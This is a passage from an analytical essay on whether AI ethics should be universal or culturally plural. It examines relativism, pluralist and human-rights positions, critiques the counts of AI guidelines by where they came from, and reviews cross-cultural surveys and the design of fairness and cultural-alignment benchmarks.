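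Even requiring consent from both the individuals and the council has a drawback. One of the 200 may want the software so that her grandmother, who can't read, can use a phone, and a council veto would deny it to both of them. But without a veto, the 200 can sell something that 3,000 people share.

### What relativism would mean

For a relativist, the community's norms settle the matter. This supports the council's decision, but it would also support a later decision that only men may record. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Cultural Relativism* (2021) explains that, on this view, the majority is right by definition, its critics are wrong, and a society that abolishes slavery has changed its norms without improving. Women who wanted to record could appeal only to the norms that exclude them.

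Many people are drawn to relativism because they value tolerance. Ess argues that this position is self-defeating, since a relativist who says that everyone ought to be tolerant is stating a universal norm. He also objects that relativism rules out a shared ethics for technology from the start, and that it leaves cultures in conflict with no common reasons to offer each other, so they may resort to force.

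None of this refutes the case for local values, because someone can believe that cultures differ without being a relativist. *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, by the philosopher James Rachels, divides the theory into six claims and points out that some could be false even if others are true. For example, societies may have different moral codes even if some moral truths hold for everyone. None of the five arguments above requires the claim that there are no such truths.

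Goffi and Momcilovic (2022), in *Respecting cultural diversity in ethics applied to AI*, come closer to relativism than most. They want to give up on a universal code of AI ethics and have countries form "regulatory clusters", each with standards that suit its members' beliefs and interests. A neutral body modelled on the World Trade Organization's dispute system would help the clusters deal with one another. Oddly, they offer the European Union's own regulation as an example of a cluster, even though the article repeats Goffi's charge of moral crusading.

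Like Goffi writing alone, they appeal to international documents, including UNESCO's 2001 declaration, which calls the defence of cultural diversity an "ethical imperative". But under the same article, no one may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights. Macklin (2014) quotes a similar limit in UNESCO's bioethics declaration. These documents support diversity within a common framework, which is different from letting each cluster decide for itself.

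The proposal would do little to help the 3,000 speakers either. Its clusters are groups of countries, so the national government would decide whether the council gets a veto. If the government sided with the company, the mediator couldn't help, because it handles only disputes between clusters, not those between a village and its national government.

### Culture as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, worries about people who use culture to get out of ethical demands. He says they can claim either that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. An official who wanted to pass the voice recordings to the police could make either claim.

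Wong doesn't oppose cultural difference, though his title makes him sound as if he does. He sees human rights as one response to the use of cultural difference as an excuse, because they are meant to be universal and enforceable everywhere. But he complains that people who apply human rights to AI have neglected culture, even though human rights theorists have long recognised its importance. As a result, the approach may not transfer easily to non-Western countries, and it is philosophically incomplete if it can't explain what role culture should play. Wong concludes that human rights need cultural values for both practical and philosophical reasons. He wants to repair the approach, and he returned to its limits in a 2025 chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*.

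His worry dates back to at least the 1990s, when some Asian governments argued that human rights reflected Western conditions and didn't suit "Asian values". In a 1991 paper quoted in Li's *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, the Chinese government said that countries understand and practise human rights differently because their histories, social systems and cultures differ. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said more bluntly that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own", a remark that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cited in his 1997 lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*.

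Sen replied that this gets the history wrong. In an article for Rediff, he granted that Confucius was rather authoritarian in some respects, as was the ancient Indian political thinker Kautilya, but so were Plato and St Augustine. Aristotle championed freedom, but only for free men. In the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen also pointed to the Indian emperor Ashoka, whose inscriptions from the third century BC praise tolerance and liberty. Asian and Western traditions both contain arguments for freedom and for obedience, so a government can't work out what its citizens value from the civilisation they belong to.

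Goffi and Momcilovic make this mistake. They write that ordinary people in cultures based on "spiritual hierarchy", such as Confucianism or Islam, don't question the ethics of decisions by legitimate authorities. They give no evidence for this claim, and it would suit the kind of government that Wong worries about.

The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments accused of slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing usually deny it and seldom defend it as part of their culture. Appeals to culture are more common in disputes over other rights, and even these disputes are often about which right comes first, not whether something is a right. That leaves room for sincere appeals to culture. In judging them, it helps to ask who gains power. A ministry that cites collective values so that it can record people's voices gains power over those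 people, while a council that refuses to hand over recordings is mostly keeping power from someone else.

### Who speaks for the community, and who pays

Still, the council might not speak for everyone. In a defence of universal rights, Cao points out that people use "tradition" and "culture" to defend many practices that deny women freedom and equality. Members of a culture also choose which of its customs to follow and which outside influences to accept. Ess describes research by Deborah Wheeler on young people in Kuwait in the early 2000s. Custom forbade young women and men to talk without a chaperone, but they talked at length in online chatrooms, and some of them married for love. Young internet users in the region also rejected things they associated with the West, such as pornography and consumerism. An AI company that had asked only the parents of young Kuwaitis about Kuwaiti values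 would have got a misleading answer.

The 200 speakers are also members of the community, and all of them said yes. Their agreement doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour, because a divided community can still have a legitimate council, just as a divided country can have a legitimate parliament. But the council has a much better claim if the speakers can argue with it in public and vote it out.

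Local codes also cost money to follow, since a company that works with 40 language communities might face 40 consent rules. Apolitical's *Why we need a pro-human cross-cultural risk management framework for AI* argues that even the existing variety of national and multinational frameworks has complicated AI governance. A large American company can hire lawyers, but a start-up in Accra may not be able to, so rules meant to protect local culture could help large foreign companies. More codes also create more chances for ethics shopping, where a company that doesn't like the council's answer looks for another group of elders who will sign.

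One way to reduce this problem is to standardise the procedure and leave the answer open. Every company would have to find out who represents a community, ask them, and publish the reply. Companies would know in advance what to do, and communities could still give different answers.

### Positions between one code and many

Several philosophers have looked for a position between a single code and relativism. They disagree about whether cultures must share principles, the reasons behind them, or only a willingness to talk.

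The Swiss theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethic based on dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Coeckelbergh explains that Küng thought ethics needs an objective foundation, but that dialogue between religions and cultures could find the shared principles. In the voice case, Küng's ethic would forbid the company to trick or force anyone into recording. It is less helpful once everyone has consented, because the speaker can say that her dignity includes deciding about her own voice, and the council can say that selling sacred stories offends the dignity of its people. Rueda, Ausín, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, note that the concept of dignity has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity and that cultures interpret it differently. According to Coeckelbergh, people have used dignity to argue both for and against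 robots that care for the elderly.

A related approach treats human rights as a minimum that each community can add to. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) presents them as values recognised across cultures that people can extend for specific contexts, especially where the rights of particular communities are at stake. Wong's amended version would fit this approach. Human rights would prevent the council from giving away the voice of a speaker who refuses, and the community could add its own requirement, so the double lock would be allowed.

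Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, starts from capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Her list includes health, practical reason and taking part in social life, and each society can realise these in its own way. She would ask whether the speakers had a real choice when they signed. If the recording fee was the village's only income that winter, perhaps they didn't. Nussbaum treats each person as an end, so the council's objection would count only to the extent that members' lives are affected, for example if they could no longer keep up a ceremony that depends on secrecy. The council itself would have no separate claim, which will disappoint anyone who thinks a people can be wronged collectively.

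John Rawls, another American philosopher, described an "overlapping consensus" in which people with different religions or philosophies accept the same political principles, each for reasons found in their own outlook. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied this idea to human rights across cultures. The company, the speakers and the council might all accept the double lock in this way. The company's lawyers might think it respects property, the speakers that it respects their autonomy, and the council that it respects the ancestors. The agreement could break down over a case that the rule doesn't cover. If a speaker died and her daughter wanted the recordings erased, while the council wanted to keep them for the language's sake, the parties would have to go back to their different reasons.

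Ess thinks that an overlapping consensus leaves people living side by side with little to do with each other. This is a harsh reading, because Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a mere truce. Ess prefers another idea of Taylor's, that people can form bonds because of their differences, and he develops it using Aristotle. We call both an apple and an appetite healthy. The apple helps to produce health and the appetite is a sign of it, so the word has two meanings, but both point towards one thing, health. Ess calls this *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one".

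To apply it, people look for a value that two practices might share, let each culture interpret that value, and then judge whether both practices aim at it. In Ess's example, Norway restricted recording people in public more tightly than the United States did, but both countries based their rules on what the people being recorded would expect. He argues that privacy works similarly. People in Germany and the United States protect it mainly for individuals, and people in China and Thailand mainly for families or groups. So Ess could accept a company that relies on individual consent in Berlin but needs the council's agreement in the village.

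The last step, judgement, has no formula. Ess relies on *phronēsis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which improves with practice and with correcting mistakes. Wong objected in 2019 that this could excuse clear evils, tolerate too much, and fail to resolve conflicts where someone has to take a stand, for example against racism or violence against women. Ess replies that any doctrine can be misused, but he agrees that people sometimes have to take a stand, and says he starts from human freedom and the rights that follow from it. If the council barred women from recording, he would probably oppose it on those grounds, and would then be relying on a universal principle, with pluralism as only one of his tools.

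Rafael Capurro, who works on information ethics across cultures, puts more weight on dialogue. He follows Raimon Panikkar, who wrote about relations between religions and held that no culture is complete by itself. Capurro wants people to find common ground by listening, rather than fix it in advance. The company would have to stop and talk to the council before going further, and the result could be a veto, a share of the profits or something nobody had thought of. But talking works best between equals, and a company with money and other languages to work on can wait much longer than a village. Capurro's approach also doesn't say what to do if the talks fail.

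Coeckelbergh combines several of these ideas by proposing a common baseline that comes out of dialogue, with flexibility in how each place interprets it. He doubts that current politics allows this, because nationalist governments leave international bodies, treat AI as an arms race and see other cultures as rivals. As a fallback, he suggests an argument in the style of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes that states should accept a few minimal rules because all of them would be worse off without any. In the voice case, his preferred approach would include the council in writing the rule. His fallback might not help the council, since states bargain for their own security and a village of 3,000 poses no threat to them.

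Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, rejects the choice between universal and relative values. He argues that both sides treat cultures as finished things, while values develop when cultures meet. He compares the result to a mosaic, in which each tile keeps its colour but the picture depends on how people arrange the tiles. Fairness, for instance, might draw on fair distribution, Confucian harmony and Indigenous ideas of reciprocity. He cites Wong's 2020 article for the relativist side, which is a poor fit because Wong is trying to improve the human rights approach.

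Younas argues that the company and the community should work out together what consent means before recording begins. They might decide that the speakers are looking after the language for their grandchildren, instead of relying on individual ownership or a council's veto. This outcome is appealing, but he doesn't say who decides if they can't agree. As evidence that such co-creation already happens, he cites recurring themes in a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks from around the world. But the frameworks would look just as similar if later ones had copied the earliest, so the recurring themes don't show that co-creation took place.

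## Who wrote the guidelines, and how far they agree

Both sides of this argument rely on the same few studies, in which researchers collected AI guidelines, noted who had issued them and counted the principles in them. Defenders cite how often the same principles recur, while critics point to where the issuing organisations are based. Most of the guidelines date from 2016 to 2021, so the counts are best read as a history of how the standard list formed.

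### How researchers counted

The best-known count is the 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues. They went through four web pages that list AI guidelines, searched Google for six English phrases such as "ethical AI", checked the first 200 results for each, and followed up citations. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and found 84. They labelled passages by hand and sorted the 1,180 labels that concerned ethics into 11 principles. Five of these appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Solidarity appeared in only six, the fewest of any principle.

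Other teams used different methods. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, chose 36 prominent documents, few enough to compare side by side. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) thought such samples too small and collected 200 documents from 37 countries for *Worldwide AI Ethics*. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, focused more on who writes these documents and why. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, searched a wider collection, including government strategies and reports, to see whether anyone had considered the Global South. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) made the most recent of these counts, *Mapping AI Ethics*, using software to look for patterns in the wording.

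| Study | Documents | Collection and languages | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Link lists, Google and citations, to April 2019; five European languages | By hand, into 11 principles |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominent documents from several regions | Eight themes, each with narrower principles under it |
| Schiff and colleagues | 88 | English-language documents, 2016 to July 2019 | Two coders per document, about 25 ethics topics; unfinished at publication |
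| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two existing inventories plus web searches; five European languages | Ten readers, then one reviewer for all 200; 17 principles |
| Roche and colleagues | 463 | Council of Europe's online tracker, to May 2021; 15 languages, but nearly all read in English | Software counted terms linked to the Global South |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 | Documents cited in earlier collections; English only | Software grouped words that occur together |

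The results look alike. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team found fairness in all of their documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. The top five principles in Corrêa's review are transparency, reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability. The same five lead in North America and Europe. In Asia, accountability is sixth, appearing in 70% of documents, behind beneficence and non-maleficence (counted together) at 74%. That gap amounts to about one document, since East Asian countries, which supplied most of the Asian documents, issued only 23.

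But when these studies find the same leading principles, they confirm one another less strongly than they seem to, because they partly analyse the same guidelines. Gornet and colleagues found that 20 of Fjeld's documents are also in Jobin's sample. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, one of Corrêa's two starting points, contains 74 of Jobin's documents.

### Where the documents came from

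Of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample, 57 (68%) were Western. The United States and Britain issued 34, the European Union and its other member states issued 19, and Canada, Australia, Norway and Iceland issued one each. Japan issued four, and India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates issued one each. No African or South American country appears in the table, and neither does China.

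The other 19 documents are international or have no stated country. If we leave them out, the Western share rises to 57 of 65, or 88%. Some of the "international" documents also come only from Europe and North America. One is a report on malicious uses of AI from institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and three American organisations, and another is a statement by European and North American radiologists. So 68% probably understates the Western share of this sample.

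The distribution is similar in Corrêa's larger sample. North America and Western Europe produced 132 of the 200 documents, or 66%, and adding nine from the European Union brings the share to about 70%. China issued 11, Japan eight and India one. South America, Africa and Oceania together account for less than 4.5%. In the collection that Roche and colleagues used, the United States, Britain and Germany produced 32% of the documents, and the EU, the Council of Europe and the United Nations another 27%. The Council of Europe (2020) also reported that guidelines and similar documents came mainly from Europe, North America and Asia.

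These figures show where an organisation is based, not necessarily who wrote its guidelines. About two-thirds of the documents in Corrêa's sample name no authors. A team in Bangalore or a consultant might have written an American company's principles.

To test whether writers in rich countries had paid attention to everyone else, Roche and colleagues searched the documents for a broad list of terms, including "Africa", "India", "developing countries" and "sustainable". Just under a third of the documents contained none of them. Terms in the "developing world" group appeared in 22%, and "Global South" and similar terms in 5.4%. Counting words is a crude test, since a Kenyan ministry has no particular reason to call Kenya a developing country, and a British one can use the phrase without consulting anyone in Kenya. But the result suggests that many of the documents contain nothing about conditions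 in poorer countries.

### Checking Goffi's numbers

Goffi, who sees the guidelines as a Western attempt to dominate AI ethics, takes several figures from Jobin's survey. He writes that the researchers identified "no less than 1,080 documents" on ethical principles, but they identified 84. He may have mistaken 1,180, the number of labels about ethics, for the number of documents. His figure is almost 13 times the correct one, and he uses it to argue that guidelines are multiplying out of control.

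His count of 57 Western documents is correct. He also cites the AI Ethics Lab's figure of 82% and settles on an overall Western share of 70%, which is close to the share in Jobin's and Corrêa's samples. A year later, Goffi and Momcilovic put the share at around 60%.

Goffi compares the West's share of the documents, which he puts at 70%, with its share of the world's population, which he gives as barely more than 15%. On these figures, Western organisations produced about 4.7 times as many documents as the West's population share would predict, while the rest of the world produced at most about a third of its proportional share. Per head, the West produced roughly 13 times as many documents as everyone else.

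The exact ratio depends on the inputs, but no reasonable choice removes the imbalance. A Western share of 60% gives a ratio of 4, and 82% gives about 5.5. The population figure is also approximate. The countries behind Jobin's 57 Western documents had a little over 900 million people, closer to 12% of humanity, which would put the ratio for that sample at about 5.7.

### What the ratio cannot show

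These studies count each guideline as one document, whether it is the OECD's recommendation, with its 47 adherents, or the ethics statement of Tieto, a Finnish software company. In Corrêa's sample, IBM issued five documents and the whole of Brazil three, but that doesn't mean IBM has more say than Brazil over how Brazilian hospitals use AI. The documents also vary in length, from under 500 words to the 294 pages of one from the engineers' association IEEE. A useful measure of influence would have to trace the laws, contracts and audits based on each document, and none of these studies does that.

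Organisations also publish guidelines for reasons that have little to do with setting rules for the world. Schiff and colleagues suggest six motives, including gaining an economic advantage, heading off stricter regulation, and looking like a leader. In its strategy, Mexico takes pride in being the first Latin American country to join an "elite club" of nations with AI plans. India, in its own strategy, lists the governments that had already published one and concludes that it must "take the plunge" to lead. A country may be missing from the count because others shut it out or because its government saw no point in publishing guidelines.

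The number of guidelines also depends on what counts as one. AlgorithmWatch leaves out adopted laws because its inventory covers voluntary commitments. It can therefore include a charter that a company has no intention of following, but miss a country's strict privacy law. Corrêa and colleagues cite a study that found that 17 of the 55 African Union members had data protection laws.

Population may not be the right yardstick either. People who build a technology tend to write more about how to build it, so one could compare guidelines with research output instead. China published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019 and the United States about 74,000, yet Corrêa's sample has 11 Chinese guidelines and 58 American ones. The United States therefore has about seven times as many guidelines per paper as China. Where AI research happens doesn't fully explain this imbalance, which may partly reflect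 the languages that Corrêa's team could read.

The ratio supports the claim that a few institutions, mostly Western, wrote most of the early documents, but it doesn't measure whether people elsewhere disagree with their content.

### The same words with different meanings

Guidelines agree much more on which principles to name than on what those principles require, which is the most important result for both sides. Jobin and colleagues show this for each principle. For transparency, some organisations want companies to publish their source code, and others want them to disclose how they use data, what a system can't do, or how much money they have invested. Data protection offices and non-profits tend to ask for audits, while companies prefer technical solutions. The documents differ on whether developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry should be responsible, and on whether an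 AI system could itself be held accountable. They also differ on whether AI should benefit customers, everyone, humanity or "all sentient creatures".

Small differences in wording can lead to quite different duties. Corrêa and colleagues compare how transparency is described in ARCC, a framework by the Chinese company Tencent, and in a guide by the consultancy PwC. Tencent calls for audits and for protecting people's right to know. PwC wants people to be able to "look under the hood", with explanations suited to each audience, but mentions neither a right nor an audit. A firm that gave every customer a clear leaflet but refused outside inspection might satisfy PwC's version and fail Tencent's.

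Such differences can be hard to interpret, as privacy shows. An Indian government paper argued that people need to know enough about data collection to give effective consent. A 2018 Chinese white paper observed that AI can obtain more information than people agreed to share. Corrêa and colleagues take both examples from Fjeld's study. They read the second as a sign that overriding consent would not violate the Chinese principle of privacy, but the observation could just as easily be a warning.

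This weakens the defenders' claim that the counts reveal a global moral consensus. If 73 documents mention transparency and mean several different things by it, they may share little more than a vocabulary. It also weakens the critics' claim that the list carries one culture's values, because about two-thirds of the documents are Western and they don't agree with each other. Many of the differences that Jobin and colleagues report are between companies, governments and non-profits, and none of these studies tested whether meanings differ more between cultures than within them. The complaint that AI ethics puts the individual before the community doesn't fit every Western guideline. One in Jobin's sample, from an ethics group that advises the European Commission, warns that collecting data about individuals could replace solidarity with "radical individualism".

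### How the method shapes the result

A sample of guidelines can have a Western majority simply because the researchers read only certain languages. Suppose Western organisations and the rest of the world have each published 60 guidelines. The researchers can read all the Western ones, but only a third of the others exist in a language they know. They collect 60 Western guidelines and 20 others, and report that 75% of guidelines are Western. None of the teams that sorted documents by hand reports reading originals in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Hindi, and Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that language may have skewed their sample towards English.

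Language is probably only part of the explanation, though. Corrêa's team, most of whom worked at a university in Porto Alegre, read Portuguese and Spanish and still found only seven Latin American documents. Western countries and institutions also dominated the 15-language collection that Roche and colleagues used, although a European organisation had compiled it. The Western majority is probably real, but nobody knows how large it would be in a complete collection. Gornet and colleagues recorded where their documents came from but chose not to draw any conclusion from this, because they knew their sample was heavily biased.

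The language filter can also produce agreement. A government that publishes a guideline in English is often writing for foreign readers, so it has good reason to use terms they already know. One of the four Japanese documents in Jobin's sample is called *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. A guideline written only for local readers might use other concepts, but foreign researchers are much less likely to find it.

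Translation doesn't fully solve this. Jobin and colleagues included an unofficial English translation of a Japanese government report. Gornet and colleagues excluded such translations, partly because an English word like "harmony" can bring in the translator's moral assumptions. Excluding them avoids relying on a translator's vocabulary, but it also leaves out the Japanese report.

A broad heading will also collect more documents than a narrow one, even if people care about both equally. In Jobin and colleagues' scheme, "dignity" covers only dignity, while "justice and fairness" includes bias, equality, diversity, inclusion, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits. A company that promises to check its data for bias is therefore counted under the same heading as a trade union that wants workers to share the profits.

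Gornet and colleagues give an idea of how much the method can change the figures. They searched their documents using keywords from Jobin's categories, and got a very different ranking:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues: sorted by hand | Gornet and colleagues: keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 59% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 18% |
| Responsibility | 71% | 35% |
| Privacy | 56% | 24% |
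| Freedom and autonomy | 40% | 6% |
| Trust | 33% | 64% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 36% |
| Dignity | 15% | 28% |

The two samples contain different documents, which accounts for some of the gap. But the figures also vary within Gornet's study. Fairness appears in 18% of documents in this search, in 48% when the keywords are "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias", and in 72% when any form of the word "fair" counts. The word "privacy" occurs in 305 of the 436 documents, although the search by theme found only 106. A percentage for how many guidelines support a principle is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers searched for it.

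Corrêa and colleagues' method made it especially hard for an unfamiliar value to appear in their results. They began with a list of principles from earlier studies and added a new one only if it appeared more than ten times and didn't fit under an existing heading. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied fewer than nine documents, so a principle found in every one of those documents but nowhere else would have been too rare to get its own heading.

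## Surveys of people and tests of AI models across cultures

Counting guidelines shows what institutions chose to publish, but not what anyone else wants from AI. To find that out, researchers have surveyed people in different countries and groups. They have also given survey questions to AI models to see whose answers the models' answers resemble. Only the surveys of people can show whether, for example, Jordanians care about privacy. If a test shows that a chatbot answers Jordanians as a Finn would, its makers may be able to fix that without changing any principle.

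### What people want from AI

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), by far the largest of these surveys, was a kind of online game that asked players whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Players strongly preferred to save more lives and to save the young, and had only weak preferences for sparing women or pedestrians. Players' own age, gender and income affected how strong a preference was but never reversed it. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which partly matched their institutions and older cultural traits. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the cluster with many East Asian and Islamic countries.

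That looks like a different ranking of shared values, since someone who hesitates to put the young first may give more weight to the old. But the visitors were volunteers with internet access, so they aren't a fair sample of their countries, even with 40 million decisions. The experiment also can't show whether people outside the West accept standard principles such as transparency and accountability, because those principles don't settle whom a car should hit.

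Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked about human control, which is closer to the list. They expected European Americans to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in charge of them, Chinese people to see themselves as part of their surroundings, and African Americans to draw on both outlooks. Each participant read about an imagined future system, such as one that manages a home or monitors wildlife. Participants rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected to it, then chose between the two descriptions of an ideal AI in each of nine pairs. The percentages in the table are derived from the average scores on four of those pairs.

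| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connecting with AI, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
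| Prefer AI that interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

All three groups thought control mattered, but European Americans rated it far above connection, while Chinese respondents rated the two about equally. So the groups seem to all value human control but rank it differently. The bottom row is harder to explain that way, because an AI that sets the terms fits badly with most versions of human oversight. Those respondents may reject the principle, or they may have pictured something more like a colleague than a machine out of control.

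The samples were small. The Chinese participants were recruited in Beijing, and they were younger than the others and mostly men. The differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The researchers don't know whether people who say they want an AI with feelings would like using one.

Group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how people rated control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the combined score for the nine pairs. Two European Americans could therefore easily disagree more about control than the average European American and the average Chinese respondent did. On connection, the gap between the two American groups (0.53) was not much smaller than the gap between African Americans and Chinese respondents (0.68).

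### Disagreement inside one country

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues studied disagreement only within the United States. They surveyed a sample of 743 people that matched the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay, often including labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Respondents picked the five most important values from a list of 12, rated some of them in particular settings, and then said which should take priority when two conflicted.

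In the census sample, 76% of people put safety in their top five values, and over 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. If people had picked at random, each value would have made the top five 42% of the time. AI practitioners were less likely than the public to pick safety and performance, and more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. They also rated most values as less important than the public did. Because their priorities differ from those of the public in their own country, a list they write is harder to describe as "American values".

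Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political differences explain about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public on fairness. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance, and 52% of the practitioners were liberals, compared with 26% of the census sample. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

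Rankings also changed with the setting. Respondents favoured performance over fairness for systems that diagnose disease or recommend films, but fairness over performance for systems that assess loans or target adverts. Apart from any argument about culture, this supports the idea that an organisation should rank values for its own work. Still, most of the disagreement was between individuals, as the setting, the sample and all the personal characteristics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how people rated each value.

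Jakesch and colleagues suspect that surveys outside the West would find starker disagreement, but they surveyed only Americans, so their results can't test this. Their method would also miss some kinds of disagreement. They based their definitions on guidelines by Microsoft, Google, IBM, the EU and others, and told respondents that a fair system "treats all people equally". Someone who thinks fairness means giving more to those who have less could rank fairness low under that definition, but couldn't propose a different one. The researchers also replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good", because people in the pilot studies didn't understand the original words.

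### Excitement is not a value

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), the biggest recent comparison of countries, covers how people in 32 countries feel about AI. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about AI products and to think that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Many people are both excited and nervous. On average, 49% think AI's potential benefits outweigh its harm to the environment and 39% disagree. More people disagree in Western Europe and English-speaking countries.

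An excited Indonesian and a nervous Canadian may want exactly the same privacy rule, so these results don't show who cares about responsible AI. One reason the two could still feel differently is trust in government, since someone who expects good rules has less to be nervous about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on Ipsos and several other surveys, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI.

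Here too, country averages hide large differences by income and age. Across the 32 countries, 70% of workers with higher incomes said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 54% of those with low incomes. The figure was 68% for Generation Z and 46% for baby boomers.

Together these surveys fit ethical pluralism better than the view that different cultures have altogether different values. But their designs favour that result, because respondents given a list of values can rank them differently but can't easily add one the researchers never thought of. None of these surveys asked representative samples in many countries to rank the standard principles or to write their own.

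### From a principle to a score

Benchmark designers often have to settle disagreements that survey researchers can simply report, because they need to mark some answers as better than others. For example, a company that wants to score its chatbot on fairness may first have to decide which answers count as fair.

A company testing a chatbot for fairness first needs to define fairness. In the American survey, it means equal treatment and not reinforcing stereotypes. The experts whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed often connected fairness with access, which would need a different test, perhaps of how well the chatbot works on a cheap phone or in a minority language. If the company decides to measure stereotypes, partly because they are easier to measure, it has made a cultural choice before anyone writes a test question.

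*Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes a stereotype test by Fort and colleagues, with 11,139 sentence pairs covering nine types of bias and seven cultural contexts. In this kind of test, one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other is usually almost identical but names a different group. Researchers check which sentence the model rates as more probable. A model with no overall preference would rate the stereotype as more probable in half the pairs. Fort and colleagues found that the models they tested favoured the stereotype for most types of bias.

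A bias test's score can depend heavily on which groups and stereotypes it includes. Suppose the company translates 1,000 American pairs for use in another country, but only 200 describe prejudices that exist there. If the chatbot chooses the stereotype in 80% of those 200 pairs and 50% of the rest, its overall score is 56%, which looks nearly neutral. A test of only the local prejudices would have given 80%. This problem is especially clear for fairness in India, because caste matters so much there.

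Someone also has to decide whether each sentence is a stereotype. If the company goes with the majority of five annotators, four in California and one in Lagos, the annotator in Lagos is outvoted whenever the other four agree. Jakesch and colleagues found that American crowdworkers had much the same priorities as the American public, so they might be a reasonable stand-in for Americans, but that is no reason to think they can stand in for Nigerians.

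Annotators affect the model as well as the test. Developers often train models on human feedback. Annotators compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these preferences inevitably reflect the annotators' cultural backgrounds. If similar people supply the training feedback and mark the test, a model could score well by matching their preferences.

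Finally, the company combines the answers into one score. If the chatbot picks the stereotype in 70% of the pairs about one group and 30% of those about another, the average is 50%, which is the ideal score, and neither problem is visible. The company also chooses how much each group counts and what score is good enough to release the product, and an auditor can't see any of these decisions from the final score alone.

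Benchmark designers face the same decisions when they test for harmlessness. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers gave models the same account of a depressed friend in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference among people. A designer who treats the English answers as correct will mark down the Chinese ones. Accepting both because each is typical of its culture isn't obviously better, since failing to suggest treatment could be harmful in either language if the friend is seriously ill.

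A test can avoid this problem by having no right answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios with two legitimate courses of action and reports how often a model chooses each. This describes a model's leanings without grading them, so the results cannot show that a model is fair.

### How researchers compare models with countries

Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the values that people in a culture report. To measure it, most researchers use the World Values Survey, in which people sampled from the general population of many countries answer the same questions. The survey's most recent completed round has 259 questions, translated into local languages, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026).

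*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later studies. Its revised version covers five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. The researchers took ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", used ten variations of that wording for all but the oldest model, and averaged the results.

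They then placed the answers on a standard map of cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. A shorter straight-line distance between a model and a country on the map means closer alignment.

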